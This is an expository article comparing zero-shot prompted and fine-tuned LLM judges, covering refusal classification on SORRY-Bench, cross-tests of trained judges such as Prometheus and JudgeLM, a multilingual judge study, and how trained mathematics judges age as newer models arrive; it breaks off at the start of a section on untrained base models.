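# Zero-shot prompting or fine-tuning for LLM-based evaluation: accuracy in one setting against portability across many

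## What it means to prompt an evaluator or to train one

An automatic evaluator assigns a verdict, label or score to a piece of text or to the output of another system. Researchers call it a judge when it runs on a language model and assesses the outputs of AI systems. Evaluators do work that would otherwise need human readers, such as marking answers to mathematics problems, scoring translations, flagging hateful posts and counting how often a chatbot complies with dangerous requests.

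The two main ways to set up an LLM evaluator are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting means writing instructions for a general-purpose language model. In fine-tuning, people label a set of examples, and a training program adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until its outputs match the labels. Fine-tuned evaluators are usually more accurate on material like their training examples, but they also tend to lose more accuracy when the material or the scoring rule changes. The choice therefore depends heavily on how many different settings one evaluator has to serve.

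### One task, set up twice

Anyone measuring a chatbot's safety must decide whether each of thousands of replies is a refusal. The opening words are a poor guide, because a model may apologise and then supply the forbidden instructions, or begin with "Sure" and supply nothing useful. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests on 44 topics, uses a written rule for such cases. A reply counts as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, whatever disclaimers surround it. Every other reply counts as refusal, even if it sounds willing to help.

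To set up the evaluator by prompting, the user only has to paste that rule into a prompt with the request and the reply, and a general language model returns a verdict. For the trained version, Xie and colleagues labelled 7,040 replies by hand, fine-tuned several models on 2,640 of them, and kept the other 4,400 as a test. A model trained this way learns the rule from the labels, so nobody has to explain it.

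Each evaluator's score is its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human labels, corrected for chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect). GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored 0.789 from instructions alone. Mistral-7B, a far smaller model, scored 0.539 with instructions and 0.810 after training. GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 0.534 to 0.838, the highest score. BERT, an older and much smaller model, scored 0.746 after training and took about four seconds to run the benchmark, against 260 for GPT-4o. But the training and test sets shared the same 440 requests, with six replies to each request in training and ten in the test. The trained models were therefore judging new replies to requests they had already seen, and their scores show the benefit of training in the setting that the labels come from.

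Prompted models have since improved. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a codebook and 25 worked examples and had it sort replies into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. It agreed with the human labels on 95 of 100 replies, a kappa of 0.857. This kappa is not strictly comparable with SORRY-Bench's, because the rule and the replies were different. With a sample of 100, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%. Still, a model with no training on the task now seems to agree with people about as well as the trained models of 2024 did.

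An evaluation can also combine the two set-ups. In *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a small trained classifier runs on every reply first, and a prompted judge receives only the replies that the classifier did not mark as refusals.

### From no labels to thousands

Several methods fall between a bare prompt and a fully trained model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a spectrum from methods that use no data from the task to methods that need a great deal. Here, the data are task labels, which are verdicts from humans or another trusted source on examples from the setting where the evaluator will be used.

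Zero-shot prompting gives the model a written definition of the task and no labelled examples, so it requires only someone who can write the definition. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of labelled examples to the prompt without changing the weights. The examples can help a strong model a little and hurt a weak one badly. In the SORRY-Bench comparison, they raised GPT-4o from 0.789 to 0.796 and GPT-3.5-turbo from 0.534 to 0.607, but Mistral-7B fell from 0.539 to 0.136.

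Calibration leaves both the model and the prompt as they are and adjusts the probabilities or thresholds that turn the model's output into a verdict. Suppose a model leans towards the word "refusal" whatever it reads. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) describes a correction for this that needs no labels at all. The user replaces the text with "N/A", records the probability the model gives each label when there is nothing to judge, and divides the real probabilities by these:

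P_corrected(k) ∝ P_raw(k) / P_null(k)

In an invented example, an evaluator given an empty input assigns a probability of 0.7 to "refusal" and 0.3 to "answer". If it then assigns 0.6 and 0.4 to a real input, dividing by the empty-input probabilities and rescaling gives roughly 0.39 and 0.61, so the verdict changes from refusal to answer.

Most calibration uses labels, typically a few hundred, to find the right adjustment. According to *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025), existing methods mostly shift the model's decision boundary and cannot rotate it, which limits what they can correct. For a refusal evaluator, moving the threshold changes how many replies count as refusals but not how the model ranks them, so it cannot fix a model that wrongly ranks polite replies as more refusing than curt ones. Some newer methods go further. The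 one in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) also takes a numerical representation of the text as input, and uses a labelled set to correct the judge's confidence separately for different groups of cases, such as pairs in which one answer is much longer than the other.

Prompt optimisation searches for better wording automatically. The program in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) first splits its scored examples into two parts. It runs a prompt on a small batch from the first part and collects the scores, along with any written feedback on what went wrong. A language model uses these to rewrite the instructions. If the new version does better on the batch, the program keeps it and scores it on the second part. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out, and the program then selects the prompt with the best average on the second part. To avoid getting stuck refining a single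 prompt, it picks its starting points from all the prompts that are best on at least one example. For the refusal task, the result might be a long prompt with a sentence on disclaimers, another on replies in the wrong language, and so on.

A prompt whose wording was chosen using labelled data has used those labels, even if it contains no labelled examples and the model's weights are unchanged. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) made this objection in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, when researchers routinely chose prompts on large labelled sets and then reported that the model had learned from a few examples. When they chose prompts for a fact-recall task using only five labelled examples, those prompts did 5 to 7 percentage points worse than the best prompt picked with plentiful labels. They proposed comparing a tuned prompt with a model trained on the same total number of labels,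 including those used to select the prompt.

Writing prompts by hand raises the same issue. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) reports reworking a judge prompt after "much trial and error", and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) adjusted its judge against a pilot of 100 replies before the full run. Both practices are sensible, but the resulting prompts are not quite zero-shot.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the model only by a small addition. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. In GPT-3, W₀ can have 12,288 rows and columns, about 151 million numbers. At a rank of 4 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together have about 98,000. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model's behaviour. For GPT-3, LoRA cut the file stored for each task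 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. One general model can therefore have a separate add-on for every setting, though each add-on still needs its own labels.

The option furthest from prompting is a fully trained encoder, a smaller language model such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa that outputs a label or a score instead of text. Training changes all of its weights. Brown and colleagues put the usual requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, but people now train encoders on far fewer. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) used 500 training labels, plus a validation set for choosing between versions. They gave prompt optimisation, LoRA and the encoder the same labels, following the accounting that Perez and colleagues had asked for. Their prompted evaluator was a decision model, which answers typed questions with a probability for each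 permitted option.

| Method | What changes | Task labels | Median cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Only the written instructions | None | None |
| Few-shot prompt | Examples added to the prompt | A handful (25 for Li and colleagues) | Longer input on every call |
| Calibration | Thresholds or probabilities | 400 | $0.04 |
| Prompt optimisation | Wording and structure of the prompt | 500, plus 376–1,000 for validation | $1.66 |
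| LoRA | Small added matrices | The same | 1.03 GPU-hours |
| Encoder | All weights of a small model | The same | 0.37 GPU-hours |

Except in the few-shot row, the label counts and costs come from Šuppa and Kopčan. Computing costs little at every step, but labels are scarce because a person has to read several hundred examples and choose a label for each.

### What changes when an evaluator moves

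A setting, or context, can be split into two parts. The input distribution P(x) describes which texts the evaluator sees and how often. The labelling rule P(y|x) gives the probability that y is the correct label for text x. It is a probability because careful annotators sometimes disagree. Settings can differ in either part without differing in the other.

An input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, changes only P(x). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a system that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. The labels keep their meaning although the pictures look very different. The same shift can happen with refusals. When Xie and colleagues translated their unsafe requests into other languages, some chatbots just repeated the request, and requests in cipher often produced gibberish. The rule counts neither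 reply as fulfilment, because neither helps, but the training data of an evaluator trained on ordinary English apologies would contain no such replies. Chatbots also change over time. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that current Chinese models often respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject, leaving things out or giving the state's account instead of using the stock apology.

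In a rule shift, or concept shift, the correct label for the same text changes. For example, published work defines "refusal" in incompatible ways. The judge prompt in *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, counts any direct attempt at a response as an answer, however irrelevant, while SORRY-Bench counts an attempt as a refusal if nothing in it serves the request. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) labels a reply that complies but adds a disclaimer a "partial refusal", whereas *Refusal Tokens* counts the same kind of reply as an answer, a decision reached after internal debate.

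Better training on the old labels cannot prevent the errors that rule shift causes. If two rules disagree on a share d of the replies, an evaluator that reproduces the first rule perfectly will have an accuracy of 1 − d under the second. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this type of shift the hardest for any system that learns from examples, because nothing in the old data indicates how the relation between input and label will change.

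A prompt has an obvious advantage here, because its writer can delete the sentence about disclaimers and write the opposite. An ordinary trained evaluator has the old rule in its weights, and changing it takes new labels and another round of training. Policy-following classifiers, which developers train to apply whatever written policy they receive, are an attempt to avoid this. The advantage is less clear under input shift. A general model was trained on a wider range of text than any one labelled set contains, which gives it some protection, but it may still interpret Malayalam or medical notes badly.

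The advantage also depends on someone being able to write the rule down. In *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, Mehta and Harchaoui (2025) analyse the error introduced by predicting a label through a description, using image classifiers that match pictures with captions. The direct predictor estimates the label y from the input x, or E[y|x]. The indirect predictor first maps the input to a description z and then estimates the label from z, or E[E[y|z]|x]. The two agree if the description captures everything in the input that bears on the label, and if the links from input to description and from description to label match those in the real task. Error can arise because the prompts suit the task poorly, which they call prompt bias. It can also arise because the label depends on something the description leaves out, which they call residual dependence.

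Their prompts are caption templates, not instructions to a chat model, so the theorems do not apply directly. Still, the two errors have counterparts here. A written definition of refusal can misstate what the annotators did or omit an annotation convention, a rule they followed that appears in neither the label's name nor its definition. A model trained on the annotators' labels may learn such a convention even if nobody has noticed it.

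In practice the inputs and the rule often change together. WildGuard, a ready-made safety classifier that was not trained on SORRY-Bench's labels, reached a kappa of only 0.606 on that benchmark. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the same classifier on replies to XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts, and found 96.3% agreement with people and a kappa of 0.93. The two tests differ in their requests, replies and annotation rules, and the XSTest result leaves out replies on which the annotators disagreed. The gap shows that a high score in one context guarantees little in another, but we can't tell how much of it each difference explains.

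### Gain, loss and how to measure them

We can compare the two set-ups by weighing a gain against a loss. The gain is the accuracy that training adds over prompting in the context the labels come from. The loss is how much the trained evaluator's accuracy drops when it is used in another context without new labels. An invented example with three contexts shows how the two trade off.

| Evaluator (invented scores) | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Average | Sets of labels |
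|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Trained in context 1 only | 90 | 74 | 70 | 78 | 1 |
| Trained in all three | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 3 |

Training an evaluator on context 1 raises its score there by 10 points over the prompted one. The trained evaluator then scores 16 points lower in context 2 than in context 1, and 20 points lower in context 3. If the three contexts matter equally, the prompted evaluator has the higher average, 80 to 78. Training on labels from all three contexts easily beats prompting, so a prompt is the better choice only if the extra labels are unavailable or too expensive.

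The weighting matters too. Let w be the share of the work that comes from the home context. Training there pays off when

gain > (1 − w) × average loss

which in this example means when more than about 44% of the items come from context 1. A team that evaluates one product with one rule is well above that line, while the maker of a general-purpose safety test may be far below it.

In practice, a prompted evaluator won't score 80 in every setting. If a trained evaluator drops from 90 to 74 in a new setting, that setting may be harder, and running the prompted evaluator there too would test this. If the prompted evaluator falls to 65, the trained one is still the better choice despite its drop.

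Nobody has a general figure for either quantity. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) found no consensus in published comparisons of text classifiers on when zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompting or fine-tuning works best. They suspect that part of the disagreement is due to chance, since the differences between models are often small relative to the sampling error.

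Comparisons also use different metrics. Accuracy is the share of items on which the evaluator's label matches the human one, and it can be high even for a poor evaluator when one label dominates. People labelled 69.6% of the SORRY-Bench replies as refusals, so an evaluator that always answered "refusal" would be right about 70% of the time. F1 guards against this by taking, for a given label, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items the evaluator gave that label that people also gave it) and recall (the share of items people gave that label that the evaluator also gave it). For numerical scores, researchers often report the correlation with human scores, which measures how closely the two rise and fall together and so does not penalise an evaluator that scores every item one point too high. Weighted kappa, common for essay grades and other ordered scales, corrects for chance as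 Cohen's kappa does but counts large errors more heavily than small ones. In the usual quadratic version, an error of two grades weighs four times as much as an error of one.

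## Judges trained on one scoring format and tested on others

By 2023 many researchers were comparing chatbots by showing their answers to GPT-4 and asking which was better. This was cheaper than hiring people, but every call cost money, the data went to an outside company, and OpenAI could change the model at any time. Several groups therefore trained small open models to use as judges instead. A much-cited study later tested how four of these judges, PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, perform outside their training conditions.

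The scoring format mattered more than any other condition. In pairwise scoring, the judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer scoring, it reads one answer and gives it a mark, for instance from 1 to 5.

### Four judges from 2023

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, started from LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. They collected pairs of answers from five models of about that size and used GPT-3.5 to judge which answer in each pair was better. The order of the answers sometimes affected GPT-3.5's verdict, so they kept only the 300,000 examples where the verdict stayed the same when they swapped the two.

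*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) used GPT-4 as the teacher. GPT-4 scored each answer in 100,000 pairs and gave its reasons, at a total cost of about $4,000.

Auto-J needed far less data. In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) wrote 332 criteria covering 58 kinds of request, from summaries to computer code, and had GPT-4 use them to judge answers. They kept its pairwise verdicts only where these matched existing human preferences. The training set had 3,436 pairwise judgments and 960 single-answer ones, so Auto-J is the only one of the four trained on both formats.

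Prometheus scores one answer at a time against a rubric supplied with each item, usually alongside a reference answer. For *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) wrote 50 rubrics by hand and had GPT-4 produce nearly everything else: 1,000 rubrics, 20,000 instructions, and five answers to each instruction, one for every score from 1 to 5. Each answer's label is the score it was written to receive.

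| Judge | Base model | Training labels | Format | Labels on its own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | LLaMA 7B (also a 70B version) | 300,000 from GPT-3.5 | Pairwise | Human |
| JudgeLM | Vicuna 7B, 13B and 33B | 100,000 from GPT-4 | Pairwise | GPT-4, rechecked by the authors |
| Auto-J | LLaMA-2-chat 13B | 4,396 from GPT-4 | Both | Human |
| Prometheus | LLaMA-2-chat 7B and 13B | 100,000 from GPT-4 | Single answer | GPT-4 |

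### The cross-tests

Each group reported that its judge came close to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, mostly on test sets built much like its own training data. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran each released model on the others' tests, changing the prompts as little as possible. They first posted the results in March 2024 and published the study in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025, with the same main conclusion.

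The first three columns of the table below give the percentage of pairs on which the judge's verdict matched the label, and the last gives the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels. Results in bold are from a judge's own test.

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | **82.4** | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | **69.0** | 40.0 | 0.417 |
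| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | **53.6** | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B, both answers at once | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | **0.864** |
| Prometheus-13B, one answer at a time | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | – |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

On their own tests, JudgeLM and Auto-J come within about three points of GPT-4, PandaLM trails it by seven, and Prometheus clearly beats it. But the Prometheus test favors the trained model. GPT-4 wrote the answers to match target scores, and it often gives a different score when it grades them afresh. Prometheus was trained on 100,000 answers written this way, so it could learn what an answer written to score a 3 looks like. Kim and colleagues considered it natural that their model would beat GPT-4 on this test. The JudgeLM test favors GPT-4, which supplied the original labels and so gets credit for agreeing with itself.

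Performance drops most when the scoring format changes. The two judges trained only on pairs reach correlations of about 0.4 on single answers. Prometheus does worse than random guessing among the three possible verdicts when it marks two answers at once. Its results improve greatly when it marks each answer separately and the higher mark wins, so much of the drop came from the unfamiliar output format rather than an inability to tell good answers from bad ones.

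Performance dropped much less when judges moved between two pairwise tests. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. It also scored highest on the Prometheus test among the fine-tuned judges other than Prometheus itself, with 0.614, close to GPT-3.5's 0.636. These results fit with Auto-J's training on both formats, though it also had a newer and larger base model than PandaLM.

Zhu and colleagues had already found a milder version of the problem, which they called format bias. Their 7B judge, trained without reference answers, agreed with GPT-4 on 75.9% of pairs. Agreement fell to 73.1% when they gave it reference answers, which should have helped. A judge trained with references reached 80.2% when tested with them. To reduce the bias, they removed the reference from a random share of the training examples, and the resulting judge reached 76.9% agreement without references and 80.4% with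 them. Developers can therefore train a judge for different formats if they know in advance which ones it will be given.

Huang and colleagues then tested the four judges, all trained on single exchanges, on multi-turn conversations, using human verdicts from MT-Bench. The judges scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, while GPT-4 scored 66.9%.

The widest gaps appeared on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is not. In four of its five parts, the wrong answer looks better on the surface, for example because it is more fluent or longer. On one of these parts, JudgeLM chose correctly 23.1% of the time and GPT-4 64.2%. The other three trained judges scored between 16.5% and 22.4%. Guessing would score about 50%, so unless the trained judges declared many ties, they must have favored the answer that looked better. On the fifth part, where the wrong answer isn't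 made to look better, they still scored only 53% to 70%, compared with GPT-4's 93.5%.

### Changing the instructions

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the trained judges would follow a rewritten rule, as a prompted evaluator can. They asked the judges to assess one quality at a time, such as factual accuracy or toxicity, and compared results from each judge's original, general prompt with results from a prompt adapted to that quality.

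Adapting the prompt mostly made no useful difference. On a test of invented facts in question answering, Auto-J scored 58.3% with the adapted prompt and 59.6% with the original, and Prometheus scored 47.9% and 48.9% respectively. GPT-4 scored 72.5%. Huang and colleagues concluded that both models had lost the general ability to understand instructions.

This conclusion is too strong for Auto-J. On SALAD-Bench, a safety test, telling it to focus on safety raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%. Its indifference to prompted criteria elsewhere may also come from a design choice. Li and colleagues showed the criteria to GPT-4 when it produced the labels but left them out of Auto-J's input, because models trained with the criteria tended to just paraphrase them. Auto-J therefore had no practice in applying criteria from a prompt. Prometheus is more worrying because it was trained specifically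 to apply new rubrics.

Adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on the PandaLM test from 68.2% to 41.1%, but GPT-4's also fell, from 75.8% to 64.9%. Asking for an explanation before the verdict separated the trained judges from the GPT models more clearly. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.4% to 70.0%, while JudgeLM and PandaLM kept answering in their usual format despite the request.

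### The argument that a trained judge is just a classifier

Huang and colleagues attribute all these weaknesses to training on a single task with a fixed prompt, which in their view turns a language model into a task-specific classifier. The model still produces sentences, but it now sorts one kind of input into one set of labels and has overfitted to its training examples.

To support this, they trained three new models on each judge's data: Vicuna-7B, writing its verdict as text; the same model with its text output replaced by a layer that gives only a label or score; and DeBERTa, an encoder about 20 times smaller. If judging well on these tests required a language model's general abilities, DeBERTa should have fallen behind.

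DeBERTa performed about as well as Vicuna, which generates text, on three of the four tests. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, against Vicuna's 82.4%. Both scored about 72% on PandaLM's test, and their correlations on Prometheus's test were 0.835 and 0.826. On Auto-J's test, however, DeBERTa scored only 31.7% and Vicuna 47.6%. Huang and colleagues suspect that many of those items were too long for DeBERTa, which could read only 512 tokens (word pieces). Auto-J's training set was also less than a twentieth the size of the others, which may be too few examples for a small encoder.

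Huang and colleagues also compared the models' outputs with one another. On the Prometheus test, the three trained models' marks correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with each other, but at only about 0.63 with GPT-4's. Models that predict the same labels well are bound to agree to some extent. If two judges had nothing in common beyond their link to the labels, their correlation with each other would be roughly the product of their correlations with the labels. That product is about 0.70 for two of the trained models, far below the observed figure, and about 0.62 for a trained model and GPT-4, almost exactly what was observed. The trained models therefore share many errors with each other and very few with GPT-4. They seem to have learned something from the training set that GPT-4 does not use when it judges.

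The results show that a model can pass these in-domain tests without being able to follow instructions, since DeBERTa can't. But equal in-domain scores don't prove that a larger model has lost that ability, because two systems can reach the same verdicts in different ways. Their scores also differ on other tests. A DeBERTa judge outperformed all the language-model judges on the four parts of LLMBar designed to mislead, scoring 42.4% on one part where the best of the others scored 26.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained to write fluent text also comes to prefer it. If so, the preference comes from the base model's earlier training and not from training it as a judge.

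They still saw a use for trained judges and proposed CascadedEval, which sends the less confident half of a trained judge's verdicts to GPT-4.

### Size or training?

The main objection to the study is that its trained judges and GPT-4 differed in more than training. The trained judges had 7 or 13 billion parameters. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but it was certainly a far larger and more capable model. When a trained 7B model does worse than a prompted GPT-4 on an unfamiliar test, the cause could be the training, the size or both.

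To tell whether training or small size causes a model's low scores on unfamiliar tests, researchers would have to test the same model before and after training, at more than one size, on both familiar and unfamiliar material. If training is the cause, the model's score on unfamiliar tests should fall after training. If the model was simply too small, it should score just as low or lower before training.

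The 2023 papers already made parts of this comparison. Kim and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-chat 13B without further training, trained on their 1,000 rubrics (Prometheus), and trained on only 12 broad rubrics from an existing test, FLASK. They also tested the 70B version without further training. The first three columns below show correlations with the labels, which on Vicuna Bench and FLASK are GPT-4's own scores. The last column tests a different format, in which the model had to choose the answer that people preferred. It did this by scoring each answer separately.

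| Model | Prometheus test | Vicuna Bench | FLASK | Human preferences (MT-Bench, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, untrained | 0.441 | 0.211 | 0.265 | 52.3 |
| 13B, trained on 12 rubrics | 0.482 | 0.307 | 0.517 | 46.9 |
| 13B, trained on 1,000 rubrics | 0.861 | 0.466 | 0.467 | 57.7 |
| 70B, untrained | 0.572 | 0.376 | 0.336 | 53.7 |

Prometheus does much worse on unfamiliar scoring formats than on the one it was trained on, as Huang and colleagues later confirmed. But it does better on every test than the model it was made from, and better than an untrained model five times its size, so training did not reduce its accuracy on unfamiliar tests. The model trained on 12 rubrics, by contrast, has the best score on FLASK, the source of its rubrics, but falls below the untrained model on human preferences. The breadth of the training data therefore matters a good deal, and trained judges differ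 too much for a general verdict.

The other base models were also poor judges, so they had little judging ability to lose through fine-tuning. Vicuna-13B failed to output a pair of scores on 77% of JudgeLM's questions. On PandaLM's test, LLaMA and Vicuna models without judge training got between 12% and 42% right, compared with 59% for PandaLM-7B.

Size helped the trained judges too. Wang and colleagues' 70B PandaLM, built on a newer version of LLaMA, had an accuracy of 66% on questions from a law school entrance exam and 77% on a biomedical set, against 47% and 52% for the 7B version. JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's human-labelled test, which it had not been trained on, rose from 65.1% at 7B to 75.2% at 33B. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was about as accurate as the 33B JudgeLM on this test, although the two papers' procedures differed slightly.

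On this evidence, model size probably explains much of the gap that Huang and colleagues measured. It was still unclear how training affects a model that is already a good judge, and in 2023 no open model of that kind was available.

### A later test in three languages

*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, May 2026) tests models before and after training. A study of agents' logs, described later, does the same with one model. The paper covers English, Spanish and Basque, which has no known related languages and is scarce in the text that models learn from. It uses three 8B base models: Llama 3.1, a version of it adapted to Basque called Latxa, and a version trained by DeepSeek on reasoning data. It also uses Llama and Latxa at 70B.

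The training data were Prometheus's 100,000 items, with machine translations into Spanish and Basque. The in-domain test was RECON, a set of 500 items that GPT-4o wrote using the same method as Prometheus. The out-of-domain test was FLASK, this time with human scores for 2,000 answers. Both tests use single-answer scoring from 1 to 5.

On the familiar test, small trained judges again matched the best prompted model. The 8B Latxa, trained on all three languages, had correlations of 0.836 in English, 0.816 in Spanish and 0.805 in Basque. GPT-5.2, which was only prompted, had 0.844, 0.818 and 0.700. Some of the skill carried over between languages, as 8B models trained only in English averaged 0.636 on Basque, compared with 0.567 for untrained ones.

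The original Prometheus also took part. Its correlation was 0.828 on RECON in English and only 0.275 on FLASK.

The most informative results are for Latxa, which Zubiaga and colleagues tested at both sizes before and after training. Each cell gives the correlation before training, then the correlation after.

| Model and test | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, familiar (RECON) | 0.526 → 0.841 | 0.501 → 0.723 | 0.460 → 0.735 |
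| 8B, unfamiliar (FLASK) | 0.301 → 0.393 | 0.193 → 0.258 | 0.213 → 0.308 |
| 70B, familiar (RECON) | 0.803 → 0.900 | 0.705 → 0.856 | 0.750 → 0.831 |
| 70B, unfamiliar (FLASK) | 0.594 → 0.440 | 0.476 → 0.350 | 0.424 → 0.336 |

Training improved the small model's results on both tests, as it had for Prometheus. It improved the large model's results on the familiar test but worsened them on the unfamiliar one in all three languages. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that the small model gained from any supervision because it lacked the knowledge to judge well, while the large one could already do the task and learned a bias toward high scores. With each pass through the training data, the large model gave more answers the top mark of 5.

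The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the paper also reports a second, lower set of scores for the untrained 70B model on FLASK (0.524, 0.421 and 0.372). Measured from these, the losses shrink to roughly half, but none disappears. In English and Spanish, the small model's marks followed the human ranking more closely after training but were further from the human marks on average.

FLASK sorts its items by criterion, so Zubiaga and colleagues could compare the 70B model's judgments on each criterion before and after training. Training made the model slightly better at judging conciseness, readability and insight, but worse at judging logical correctness, factuality and harmlessness, and at recognising whether an answer admits what it doesn't know. This resembles the LLMBar result, in which trained judges preferred polished answers to correct ones.

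Zubiaga and colleagues conclude that prompting a large model is better than fine-tuning on related data from other domains when there is no training data from the target domain. On FLASK, GPT-5.2 had the highest correlations, at 0.684 in English, 0.577 in Spanish and 0.606 in Basque.

The central finding of Huang and colleagues has therefore held up with newer models, and its causes are clearer. Small trained judges do badly on unfamiliar material largely because they are small, but a large model can also lose ability through training. The evidence for that loss comes from only one 70B model and one unfamiliar test, FLASK. FLASK differs from the training data in both its material and its scores, which come from people instead of GPT-4, so the study can't show whether the input shift or the rule shift did more harm. The study also didn't retest the change from pairwise to single-answer scoring,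 so the evidence on that change still comes from the judges of 2023.

Training on someone else's labels may still be worthwhile for a team that can run only an 8B model, but it doesn't make up for the difference in size. On English FLASK, the trained 8B Latxa scored 0.393, while the 70B version scored at least 0.524 with prompting alone.

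## Trained judges of mathematics answers when newer models arrive

When Huang and colleagues moved trained judges between tests, the questions, scoring format and source of the labels often changed together. A judge can also go out of date on the same task when newer models write the answers it assesses. This is an input shift, because the answers change but the labelling rule does not.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this shift in isolation. They posted the study in September 2025 with results for mathematics only, then added a second set of questions for the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

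### Answers from weaker and stronger models

The mathematics questions come from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style problems with known answers. Nine open models, released between June 2024 and March 2025, answered each problem 20 times. Four were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the other five were right 42% to 50% of the time. Singh and colleagues call these groups weak and strong generators, and use them to represent older models and their newer replacements.

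Each item given to the judge is a pair of answers to one problem, one right and one wrong, both written by the same generator. A judge therefore can't succeed by learning that one model's style tends to go with correct answers. The weak and strong sets use the same problems, so differences between problems can't explain differences in the scores.

Singh and colleagues trained judges from the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. GPT-4o judged each training pair several times and explained its verdicts, and the known answers showed which judgments were right. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the base model learns to imitate the right judgments. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on a right and a wrong judgment of the same pair, which raises the probability of the right one relative to the wrong one. A third recipe combines SFT and DPO. Each mathematics judge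 had about 70,000 training examples, none written by its own base model.

A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right answer in both orders. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 0%, and one that chose at random each time would score 25%.

### FutureProof and RefreshAdvantage

Call a judge trained on weak generators' answers "old" and one trained on strong generators' answers "refreshed". The two main measures are

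FutureProof = Acc_strong(old) − Acc_weak(old)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(refreshed) − Acc_strong(old)

where Acc_strong and Acc_weak are accuracy on strong and weak generators' answers. FutureProof is negative if the old judge does worse on the newer answers. RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy that a team gives up by keeping the old judge. The table gives the results for mathematics problems that the judges had not seen in training, in percent, with the differences taken before rounding.

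| Base model | Recipe | Old judge, weak answers | Old judge, strong answers | Refreshed judge, strong answers | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 42.2 | −4.1 | 0.3 |
| | DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 40.9 | −5.5 | 7.0 |
| | SFT+DPO | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 | −3.2 | 4.0 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.9 | −4.0 | 2.0 |
| | DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 59.2 | −1.6 | 4.3 |
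| | SFT+DPO | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 | −3.5 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.7 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| | DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 | −3.2 | 4.4 |
| | SFT+DPO | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 | −6.2 | 5.9 |

Every old judge did worse on the strong generators' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points, and every refreshed judge beat its old version on those answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Each test has 2,500 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about two points either way. The smallest differences could therefore be chance, but the consistent direction probably isn't. Refreshing improved the scores of judges trained with SFT alone by at most two points, and those of the others by about four or more.

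The second question set, MMLU-Pro, is multiple-choice and covers 14 fields, including law, psychology and the sciences. The pattern there was the same but weaker, with FutureProof ranging from −0.1 to −1.8 points and RefreshAdvantage from 1.3 to 4.4. Singh and colleagues suggest that newer models' answers are less of a problem for trained judges when questions depend on knowledge rather than long mathematical reasoning.

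### The untrained models on the same answers

The new answers may simply be harder to judge, and the base models' scores before any judge training help to check this.

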